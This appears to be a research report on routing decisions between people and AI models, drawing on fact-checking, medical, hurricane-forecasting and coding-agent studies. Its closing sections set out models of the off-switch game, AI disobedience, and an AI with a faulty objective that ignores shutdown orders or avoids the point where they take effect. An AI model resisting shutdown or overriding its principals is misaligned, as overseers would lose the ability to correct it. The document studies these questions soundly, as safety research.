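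In another example, the unassisted raters all chose the right answer, while the assisted raters all chose the wrong one, though with less confidence. The model's confidence was also low enough for a router to send the case to people, but this would have produced the right answer only if those people were unassisted.

The subtasks often left people with little to do. On questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Dividing up a question can also hide a right answer. When asked to identify a Danish film director from clues about birth years, Gemini found the right name, but the interface showed only its subtasks. Three raters each started from a different filled-in fact, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

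Assistance made little difference to the accuracy of the combined system. With Sonnet, the best routing rule reached 67.5% when people saw candidate answers and 68.0% when they had no help. With Gemini, it reached 66.2% when people had subtasks and 65.7% when they didn't. Much of the gain from assistance comes from cases where the AI is right, and a router usually uses the AI's answer on those anyway.

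### Why an informative AI can make people worse

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a mathematical account of how good information can lead to worse decisions. For squared error and some related measures of loss, they prove that the benefit of showing someone an AI's answer equals

- the value of the AI's new information − the penalty for misusing it.

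The first term is how much the AI's answer would reduce the expected loss of an ideal reasoner who already knew everything the person knows. The second is the extra loss from the person combining the answer with their own knowledge imperfectly. Seeing the answer makes the person do worse whenever the second term is larger than the first, although more information never makes an ideal reasoner do worse.

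They examine one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, in which people treat two sources as independent although both draw on the same evidence. They describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI that each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of illness. If the two judge independently, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. But if both rely on the same mark on the same X-ray and always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks the shared evidence will put it at 83.1%.

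#### Low, medium and high overlap

Whether assistance helps in their main model depends on how much the AI knows and how much of that the person knows already. Suppose someone is estimating a quantity. Using only general background knowledge, their average squared error is 1. They also have 20 equally informative clues, which reduce the error to 0.5. The AI has a clues of the same kind and reports their average, and s of its clues are ones the person also has. If the person treats all the AI's clues as new, the average squared error is

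- 20/n + 40s/n², where n = 40 + a.

Here n is the sum of the person's 20 clues, the AI's clues, and the background knowledge, which is equivalent to another 20 clues. The first term is the error there would be if no clues overlapped. The second is the error that overlap adds, both because the AI contributes fewer new clues and because the person counts the shared ones twice.

| AI's clues | AI alone | Person with AI, one-third shared | Person with AI, two-thirds shared | Person with AI, five-sixths shared |
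| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.625 | 0.444 | 0.503 | 0.533 |
| 18 | 0.526 | 0.416 | 0.488 | 0.523 |
| 24 | 0.455 | 0.391 | 0.469 | 0.508 |
| 48 | 0.294 | 0.310 | not possible | not possible |

The person alone has an error of 0.500, so figures below that mean assistance helps. The last two cells are impossible because the AI can't share more than the 20 clues the person has.

When the person already has one-third of the AI's clues, the AI's assistance always helps them, and the assisted person does best until the AI becomes much stronger. When the AI has 48 clues, it does better alone.

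With two-thirds of the clues shared, the best arrangement changes twice as the AI improves. When the AI has 12 clues, the person should work alone. An ideal reasoner could use the AI's answer to reduce the error by 0.022, but double-counting the shared clues adds 0.025, so seeing the answer slightly increases the person's error. At 18 clues, the person using the AI's answer does best, and at 24, the AI alone does best.

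With five-sixths shared, assistance is never the best option. The person should decide alone until the AI is stronger, and the AI should decide alone after that.

The boundary between low and medium overlap is always one-half in this model. The boundary between medium and high overlap is three-quarters here, and it rises as the person's clues become more valuable relative to their background knowledge.

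Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting, the AI will eventually do better without them. They suggest training AI to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from what people already know. Double-counting may also help explain why evidence worked better than verdicts in the fact-checking study, because someone who sees a source can tell whether they have already taken it into account.

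The model probably doesn't explain everything that went wrong in the oversight studies. It assumes that people form their own estimate and then give the AI's too much weight, but a rater who picks a plausible candidate without working on the question hasn't counted any evidence twice. The general equation covers this misuse too, but the boundaries between low, medium and high overlap don't. The three studies also didn't measure how much evidence people and the AI shared, so it is hard to say which column of the table they belong in.

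### Trials with doctors

Medicine has the most experiments in which professionals, rather than crowd workers, use AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that giving radiologists AI predictions made their diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions with their own information imperfectly. Amin and colleagues cite this experiment as early evidence of the problem.

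*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, that randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources with or without a language model. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it made little use of its advantage.

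*From Tool to Teammate* reports better results from a more structured arrangement. In this randomised trial, 70 clinicians used a version of GPT designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Clinician with usual resources | 75% |
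| Clinician gives an opinion first, then sees the AI's | 82% |
| Clinician sees the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Clinicians did significantly better with either form of collaboration than with the usual resources. The two forms did not differ significantly from each other or from the AI alone, but a trial of this size could miss a real gap of five or eight points. If the AI alone really was better, the clinicians lost more by departing from its answers than they gained by correcting them. The trial is good evidence for giving the AI to clinicians who would otherwise work without it, but much weaker evidence for having clinicians review every answer from an AI that could decide alone.

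The form of the advice also seems to matter in medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard answer to a radiology case were 5.0 points more accurate than those without advice (confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate (−4.0 to 9.0). Both intervals included zero, so this experiment neither supports nor rules out the idea that a list is better than a single answer.

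Newer trials cover more specialised care. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, compared AI-assisted care with usual care for patients with complex heart conditions. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* assigned 53 participants to work with AI and 44 to work without it on difficult kidney cases. Comparing people with and without AI can show whether it helps them, but researchers also need to score the AI alone on the same cases to find out whether people add anything to it.

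### How to test a form of assistance

An organisation should measure how assistance affects people's accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong, because correcting those errors is the main reason to ask people. Overall accuracy can be misleading, even about whether assistance helps on the cases people will decide.

In the earlier three-group example, the original AI was right on 89.7% of all cases but only 60% of the hard ones, which were the only cases worth sending to people. Suppose that, as the results of Shi and colleagues suggest, candidate answers raise human accuracy by 7.3 points where the AI is right and lower it by 16.1 points where it is wrong. In a test on all the service's cases, candidate answers would appear to raise human accuracy by about five points, but on the hard cases they would lower it from 75% to about 73%.

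Given these effects, candidate answers help only on groups of cases where the AI is right more than 69% of the time. Subtasks help above 56%, so they would raise accuracy on the hard cases by about a point. A router that is good at finding the AI's errors makes over-reliance more harmful, because it sends people more cases where the AI's advice is wrong. Jain and colleagues also found that, when the AI was more confident about a sentence, some forms of assistance worked better than evidence, but people don't need to decide those sentences.

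The organisation should measure people's accuracy separately on the AI's right and wrong answers, then weight the two results by how often the AI is right on the cases the organisation plans to send to people. Accuracy on the AI's errors is not enough, because on yes-or-no questions someone who always contradicts the AI will correct every error and get everything else wrong. If some errors are much worse than others, such as approving an unsafe action, the organisation should report those separately too.

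One way to collect the data is to have people judge each case before and after seeing the AI's output. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then reassessed them on the same day with a model's main diagnosis and five alternatives. This can show how often people correct a mistake and how often they abandon a right answer. But people may also change their minds because they see a case twice, so a comparison group should reassess the cases without the AI.

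In everyday use, asking people for a verdict before they see the AI's also preserves an independent human judgement, which the organisation needs to measure the opportunity and to retrain its router. Shi and colleagues suggest that this might reduce over-reliance, though they did not test it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their opinion first scored three points lower than those who saw the AI's first, a difference that could be due to chance.

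The better the AI, the harder it is to test assistance, because there are fewer errors to learn from. If the AI is right 98% of the time, 1,000 test cases contain only about 20 errors. With the accuracies that Shi and colleagues measured, people would correct about seven of these without help and four with candidate answers, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The organisation can add cases that it knows the AI got wrong, or use simulations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used simulations to look for over-reliance among doctors before any use with real patients. But if reviewers notice that the AI is wrong unusually often, they may become more suspicious of it than in their normal work, and the test will underestimate over-reliance.

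## Shifting decisions to the AI as it improves

When a developer replaces a model, the people who check its answers stay the same, so an organisation would like to reuse what it has learned about its reviewers and measure only the new model. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a way to do this for yes-or-no questions, and its August 2026 revision applies the method to a recent model.

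### Comparing people with the AI at each estimate

Suppose the question is whether a statement is true, and x is the AI's calibrated estimate of the probability that it is. Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. An AI deciding alone would answer "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. The policy comes from comparing the two:

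- If V(x) is higher than the AI's chance of being right, a person sees the estimate and decides.
- Otherwise, the AI's answer stands.

This is the earlier deferral rule with no penalty for asking, except that V measures people's accuracy when they can see the AI's estimate. V therefore includes the effects of any tendency to ignore the AI, copy it or stop working when its estimate looks certain, so nobody has to model those habits separately. A person who used the estimate perfectly would never do worse than the AI, since they could copy its answer whenever they had nothing better. Where V falls below the AI's accuracy, people are misusing the estimate, and the organisation should automate those decisions.

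If people stop working once the AI looks confident, a vaguer message might lead to better decisions than the exact estimate. Showing the exact estimate is best when V is convex (curves upwards), because people's average accuracy across two different estimates is then at least as high as it would be if they saw only the average of the two.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's message conveys. A message of 70% must lead to the same accuracy whether the AI's own estimate is exactly 70% or is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. If this holds, V describes the people, the spread of x describes the AI, and an organisation can measure the two separately.

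### Five policies for fact-checking

In July 2024, researchers had 1,501 American adults from the online platform Prolific each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the estimates without web access, and the researchers calibrated them against the known answers. The participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct classification. They were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

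These similar averages hid large differences. People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69, but outside that range they would have done better by copying it. When the estimate was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time.

The researchers used this first stage to predict the accuracy of five policies. In September 2024 they tested the predictions on 2,000 new people, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy. The last column averages human time over all statements, including those the AI decided.

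| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides outside 0.33–0.69; people see its estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides outside 0.40–0.67; people don't see its estimate on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
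| People decide everything without the estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points over having people decide everything with its advice, and more than halved the work. The best policy also beat full automation by 1.6 points. Showing people the estimates on their share of the statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V is nearly flat in the middle, so knowing whether the AI's estimate is 0.4 or 0.6 hardly helps people. The policy with estimates took a quarter more human time, partly because it sends people more statements, so an organisation that pays its reviewers would probably choose the policy without them.

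A cleverer way of combining the two judgements would not have helped much either. The researchers fitted a formula that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's estimates, and it reached 75.3%.

The third row of the table matches an older finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was stronger, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. But in most of the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues got the same result from that arrangement, but a better one when they divided the cases between the same people and AI. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence against routing. Its experiments also predate the models that organisations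 now use.

### Why people underused confident advice

When people saw a rough estimate of 0.81, they were right 78% of the time, but they would have been right 81% of the time if they had copied the AI. They did worse mainly because they overrated their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

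Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to their own evidence and to the AI's. In a simple version of their model, the right weight for each is 1 if the two sources are independent. People gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Correcting their overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their underweighting of the AI's would have added only 0.1.

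The earlier radiologist experiment, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, found nearly the opposite. Radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's a weight of 0.26. Crowd workers may therefore benefit most from feedback on their own mistakes, and radiologists from evidence that the AI is reliable. Double-counting of shared evidence was probably a minor problem in the fact-checking experiment, since people's judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated after controlling for the right answer.

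People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when its estimate was 1 than when it was 0.5. This had only a small effect on the quality of their own evidence.

Automating the cases where the AI is confident gives a larger gain in accuracy than exaggerating its confidence so that people follow it more, and it doesn't require misleading anyone. The researchers worked out an exaggeration policy that reports certainty whenever the AI's estimate is 0.75 or higher. Accuracy would reach 74.7% if people kept responding to the figures as before, but would fall to 73.3% once they learned what the exaggerated figures meant, slightly below the 73.5% for honest estimates.

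### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

To see what a better model would change, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, for estimates on 5,000 of the statements. They calibrated the estimates and combined them with the V they had measured in 2024. No new people took part, so every figure below that involves people is a prediction.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
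| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 80.4% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 74.1% | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 14.2% | 13.9% |

With the strongest version of Sol, people still receive 13.9% of statements, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4, before rounding. Most of these statements have estimates near 0.33 or 0.69, where people are barely better than the AI. People gained one extra right answer for every 20 statements they decided with GPT-4o, and would gain one for about every 35 with Sol.

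Counting even a small burden for each review changes the policy. If asking a person is as bad as 0.04 of an error, as in the earlier worked example, the burden of reviewing 13.9% of statements equals 0.56 points of accuracy, while the reviews gain 0.4. With GPT-4o, the burden was 1.8 points and the gain was 2.3. The organisation could instead send people only the statements on which they are more accurate than the AI by more than four points. If that advantage shrinks evenly from 12 points at an estimate of 0.5 to zero at the edges of the review range, those statements have estimates between about 0.39 and 0.63, and Sol gives few estimates in that range.

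Errors in the reference labels make even this small gain doubtful. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. If that share holds, about 80 of every 1,000 statements count against Sol because of a faulty label, while the predicted gain from using people is about four statements per 1,000. A sample of 20 is small, but the number of faulty labels would exceed the gain even if they caused only a third of the apparent errors.

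### Whether people's accuracy carries over to a new model

The recalculation assumes that V is the same for Sol as for GPT-4o. The experiment supports part of this assumption. When people saw one of three rough estimates, their accuracy with each was about what the first stage had predicted, so V still applied when the AI's messages changed.

It held up less well when people saw no individual estimates. They were right 68.9% of the time, compared with a prediction of 67.3%. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also easier for people. Accuracy therefore depended partly on the statements themselves, and a new model changes which statements get each estimate.

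An estimate of 0.5 from GPT-4o often meant that the model didn't remember an obscure fact, which a person could look up. Sol can search the web, so the same estimate from Sol may mean that it searched and the evidence was unclear. A person who finds the same pages will probably be right less than 62% of the time. If people and the AI have exactly the same information, people can do no better than the AI, whatever estimate it gives.

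A small change would eliminate the gain. The gain is 0.4 points overall and people receive 13.9% of the statements, so their average lead over the AI on those statements is about three points. If people were three points less accurate on them than V implies, sending them all to people would gain nothing. Between July and September 2024, people's overall accuracy with the estimates fell by 1.2 points even though the AI had not changed.

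The calculation also tends to overstate the gain. It takes the better party at every value of x, so the predicted gain can never be negative, and chance errors in V can make people look better than they are. For GPT-4o, the recalculation gives a gain of 2.3 points over full automation, while the gain measured in the second stage was 1.6. This difference of 0.7 points is larger than the predicted gain with Sol.

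Other studies also suggest that V would change. The crowd workers in the study by Xu and colleagues did not outperform GPT-5-mini even where it was least confident, while Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers improved with practice. An old V can give a first estimate of how much people might still add, but an organisation needs new human judgements before relying on that estimate.

### Hurricane forecasts

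Hurricane forecasters already work with an AI that usually beats them at part of their job. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast for each storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult many computer models first, and in 2025 they began using AI models in real time, including one from Google DeepMind. Their official forecasts of Atlantic storms' tracks had just set accuracy records at every lead time, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025).

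Forecasters who have the AI's forecast can copy it, so comparing the official forecast with the AI's shows whether departing from the AI helps on average. In 2025 the results were mixed. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, found that the DeepMind model predicted Atlantic tracks slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it predicted tracks better from two to five days ahead. For the intensity of Atlantic storms, the official forecast was better at 12 hours and four days ahead and about equal at other lead times. Some AI models' forecasts didn't always arrive in time that year, so forecasters couldn't always have copied them.

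The AI's lead on tracks was larger in 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), an article from the Miami television station Local 10, reports that through 6 September the DeepMind model's five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's. Official five-day errors in 2025 averaged 162 nautical miles in the Atlantic and 100 in the eastern Pacific, so a 30% reduction would be roughly 30 to 50 nautical miles. The model predicted storm strength only about as well as the forecasters did.

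The 2026 figures may rest mainly on Pacific storms. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes the Atlantic season as quieter than normal, and the first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, formed only in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted that Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. A forecaster who had given the AI the same weight as each conventional model would have put the storm too far west. A week after landfall, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported that the DeepMind model's track forecasts for the season were still more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

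#### When forecasters depart from the AI

Forecasters sometimes accept a larger error on purpose. A model's predicted storm track can swing back and forth every six hours, and officials can't order and cancel evacuations that often. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually until they are sure a shift is real.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, suggests that human forecasters can still help when an AI is more accurate on average. DeepMind's model had a much lower average track error than the official forecast, but its early predictions jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. If he is right, emergency managers could plan around the correct track earlier, a benefit that average error doesn't measure. This is one expert's reading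 of one storm, though.

Forecasts may not need a person to keep them steady. The centre could average the AI's last few forecasts and compare the result with the official track on error and steadiness. If the average did as well on both, forecasters' caution would not be a reason to prefer their track. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 were steadier than those of several leading models, but that comparison doesn't include the DeepMind model.

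The same gap affects the evidence on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Over those three years, forecasters detected more of these episodes than the models they were compared with, and had a better balance of misses and false alarms. It is unclear whether they also outperform the DeepMind model.

On the evidence so far, the AI's track forecast would be a sensible default four and five days ahead, and forecasters would give a reason when they depart from it. The case for defaulting to the AI on storm strength is much weaker. These comparisons also don't show how well forecasters would do without the AI, since its output may have improved the official forecasts.

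### What to re-estimate at each release

A routine for each new model can build on the approach of Agarwal and colleagues, with additions to cover that approach's weaknesses.

1. Run the new model on recent cases with known answers that were not in its training data, and recalibrate its confidence. A new way of asking for confidence also calls for this step. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to state a probability, instead of calculating one from the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false", its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%.
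2. Recheck a sample of the model's apparent errors, and correct faulty labels before comparing the AI with people.
3. Use the old V to predict the accuracy of full automation, of people deciding everything with advice, and of the best division between them. Subtract the cost of asking, and weigh misses and false alarms separately if one is worse.
4. Collect new human verdicts on the cases that the best division would send to people, and on some just outside that range. Reviewers should see exactly what they would see in normal work.
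5. Choose new cut-offs from these verdicts, separately for each kind of case where there are enough of them, and check the resulting policy on cases that played no part in choosing it.

The fourth step takes the most human work. If people are right on about 65% of these cases, 1,000 verdicts on different cases give a standard error of 1.5 points, just enough to detect a three-point lead over an AI whose accuracy on them is already well known. With a model like Sol, which would send people 13.9% of cases, the organisation would have to run the AI on about 7,200 cases to find those 1,000. If the test costs more than the largest possible gain from involving people is worth, full automation is the reasonable choice until something else changes.

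### When to switch the default decider

The default decider matters most when the router has little evidence or its cut-offs are out of date, so the organisation should choose it by comparing how well the AI would do if it decided everything with how well people would do if they decided everything, with whatever assistance they would have. With GPT-4o, the two were within about a point of each other, so the choice of default hardly mattered. With Sol, the AI is predicted to lead by 3.4 points, and having people decide would also take up their time.

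The AI should become the default decision-maker for a kind of case once the savings from not asking people outweigh any loss of accuracy on recent examples. The organisation should measure accuracy separately for each kind of case, because a model can improve overall and still get worse at one kind. If neither the AI nor the people have a record on a kind of case, the organisation should first have both judge a sample.

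Sometimes the data can't show whether to keep asking the human. In the three-group example, the human's three-point lead over the improved AI on hard cases fell just short of the four points needed to justify asking. Suppose that only the human is right on 15% of these cases and only the AI on 12%. A test on 500 hard cases would then measure the human's lead with a standard error of 2.3 points, which is far too imprecise to show whether the lead is above or below four. But a wrong choice does little harm when the lead is this close to four points, so the organisation can act on its best estimate without waiting for a statistically significant result.

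Dismissing the reviewers is hard to reverse, because once the AI decides everything, people lose practice and the organisation stops collecting the human verdicts it needs for the next comparison. The organisation should change the router first and keep enough reviewers to judge a random sample of cases. It can reduce their number after the AI has kept its lead through another release or two.

After the switch, reviewers who overrule the AI should record why, so that the organisation can later check which reasons led to better decisions. At the hurricane centre, this would mean scoring changes made to keep the forecast steady separately from those based on signs that a storm is about to strengthen. Forecasters could then make only the kinds of changes that help.

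## Choosing which decisions stay with people despite lower accuracy

An organisation that lets an AI decide by default may still want people to have the final say on some decisions. Four reasons for this don't depend on who is right more often: some errors are rare but disastrous, many copies of one model can make the same mistake, someone has to answer for the outcome, and some questions are about what people want. Each is a reason to involve people, though often in some way other than approving every case.

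### Rare errors with very large costs

When some errors do far more harm than others, the deferral rule can favour a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI, as it did for the salmon river. The choice depends on how many of the AI's worst errors the reviewer would catch.

For coding agents, which write and run code on a user's computer, very few decisions may need to stay with people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the actions of its agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and missed six that testers rejected. The gap is very large, though people may do somewhat better in real work,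 since the testers had no projects of their own at stake and Anthropic was promoting the check.

Rare errors are also hard to measure. If an AI makes no disastrous error in 3,000 cases, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. That is a good reason to distrust the AI, but the reviewer's error rate is just as uncertain after the same 3,000 cases. A fixed limit, such as a cap on payments or a ban on deleting backups, may protect better than the judgement of either the AI or the reviewer. Anthropic designed its check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

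### Errors shared by many copies

Suppose 100 hospitals receive the same new kind of scan on the same day. They all use one model, which has a 2% chance of misreading it at every hospital. Each hospital's doctors have a 5% chance of misreading it, independently of the others. On average, the model makes two errors and the doctors make five, so the model is better if every error is equally harmful.

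Now suppose the health service can cope with up to 20 errors, each causing 1 unit of harm, but a larger number overwhelms it and causes 1,000 units in total. The expected harm from the model becomes 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The expected harm from the doctors is still about 5, because more than 20 independent errors almost never happen at once.

This argument therefore holds only if the harm grows faster than the number of errors and people's errors are independent of the model's. Their errors won't be independent if the doctors see the model's answer first and tend to accept it. A second model could be a cheaper safeguard, though in the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors than groups of people did.

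If the same kind of scan keeps arriving for weeks, people don't have to read all of them. A few hospitals could read theirs without the model, and repeated disagreements with the model's readings would reveal the shared error. This warning comes too late if all the harm happens on the first day.

### Accountability

Patients, customers and courts need someone to be accountable for a decision. But a person who approves every action and catches one in seven dangerous commands takes on the blame for the other six without making the system much safer.

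Whoever answers for a system needs the power to overrule it and a record of what it did, but that record is often missing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions. It recommends that teams review those actions as well as the code, and agree on who checks the effects of those actions. A manager who sets the cut-offs, audits a sample of decisions and can withdraw the AI can more reasonably be held accountable than a clerk who routinely approves each decision.

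Some decisions stay with people because the person affected has a right to a human decision. If a defendant is entitled to a ruling from a judge, they keep that right even when an AI would be more accurate.

### Questions about what people want

Some of the fact-checking study's researchers argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human values, because something is a human value only if people hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI's action, even after careful thought, the action isn't in line with human values. The researchers accept that people can misjudge their own values, especially under time pressure, and suggest using deliberation and AI help to draw out better answers.

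One objection is that people's answers change with how someone frames the question or what they have read recently, so it isn't clear what an accurate answer would be. On this view, AI developers should look for an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement, rather than only trying to make people more accurate.

Another objection is that an AI could predict a committee's verdict. If the prediction were good enough, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Meeting might even make things worse, since an AI could manipulate the members.

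The definition shows that people are the source of the facts about what they want, but not that they are the best at stating those facts. An AI may well predict that a customer will regret a purchase. But nobody can check such predictions without sometimes asking people, particularly in situations that are new to everyone. Some choices also count because people made them, which is why even a perfect forecast of an election could not replace holding one.

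The argument also supports asking the people affected rather than an arbitrary human reviewer, because a stranger has no special authority on which hotel a customer would like.

### The off-switch game

When an AI is unsure what someone wants, it may do better by asking, even if nobody has programmed it to obey. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI whose only aim is to benefit a human, but which is unsure how much the human would value a certain action. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch.

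Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, and that switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5
- Asking a perfect judge: 0.9 × 10 = 9

The perfect judge allows good actions and blocks bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a judge is never worse than the AI's best alternative, and is better whenever the AI is unsure whether the action will turn out well or badly. The advantage is the smaller of the expected gain from good outcomes and the expected loss from bad ones. Here these are 9 and 4, so asking is better by 4.

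A judge who errs 20% of the time, on good and bad actions alike, is still worth asking:

- 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 40 = 6.4

This judge is right 80% of the time, while an AI that always acts is right 90% of the time. Asking the judge is still better because the judge stops most of the bad actions, which would each lose 40, while wrongly stopping a good action only forgoes a gain of 10. If the judge's error rate is e, the expected value of asking is 9 − 13e. This falls below 5, the expected value of always acting, when e is above 4/13, or about 31%.

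#### An overconfident AI

Suppose the AI wrongly believes that the action is good with probability 0.99. This changes the AI's calculation even though the action and the judge are the same.

| | AI believes 0.9 | AI believes 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | 5 | 9.5 |
| Ask a perfect judge | 9 | 9.9 |
| Ask a judge who errs 20% of the time | 6.4 | 7.84 |
| Error rate above which asking stops paying | 31% | 4% |

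The AI now acts without asking this judge, and the true average value falls from 6.4 to 5. Of 1,000 such actions, 100 do harm. The judge would have blocked 80 of those, but also 180 good ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident AI will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so a developer can't solve the problem of overconfidence just by making the AI doubt everything.

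#### Which mistakes the judge makes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a fallible human who errs mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, this person allows 73% of the good actions in this example and 2% of the bad ones. The person errs 24% of the time overall, but asking them is worth 6.5, slightly more than asking the judge who errs 20% of the time.

Real reviewers may have the opposite weakness. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but a reviewer who approved a random 97% of actions would lower the value from 5 to 4.85, because the blocked actions would be no more likely to be bad than the approved ones.

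### Obeying people who make mistakes

An organisation could avoid relying on the AI's calculation by requiring it to obey. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study the drawbacks of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a human gives a series of orders, and the AI uses them to infer what the human wants. They prove that always obeying is best only if the human never gives a mistaken order. Otherwise, an AI with a correct model of the human does better by sometimes disobeying. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but not a child who presses the button by accident.

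The result depends on the AI's model being correct. In simulations where the model lacked some of the features that the human cared about, the AI disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A booking assistant that knew about price and location but not noise, for example, might treat a customer's preference for quiet hotels as a series of mistakes. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. It made the AI more obedient, and the AI still did better than one that always obeyed.

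Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether an AI's model is missing features. The AI obeys the first ten orders while working out what it would otherwise have done. If it would often have disobeyed the human's first order, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that AI should eventually decide when to follow orders, but for now developers should make sure it errs on the side of obedience.

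#### Faulty objectives

A test for one kind of fault may miss others. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers an AI with a 10% chance of having a sign error in its objective, which would make it pursue what the human wants to avoid. The faulty AI ignores an order to shut down because the order gives it no reason to doubt its objective. The possible loss in this example is so large that no strategy gives the human a positive expected value.

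If the AI is hard-coded to obey the shutdown order, the human can get 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the large loss returns if the AI can avoid the situation in which the order takes effect. Carey argues that obedience to shutdown should depend on one small part of the system that people can verify, not on the AI's whole understanding of what people value.

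#### How much a human "no" should change the AI's mind

A human might also send a misleading signal. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an AI deciding whether to book a hotel for a customer. The booking's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +90, so the AI is 90% sure the customer would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable customer first is worth 40.5. If the customer's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the AI does better by not asking.

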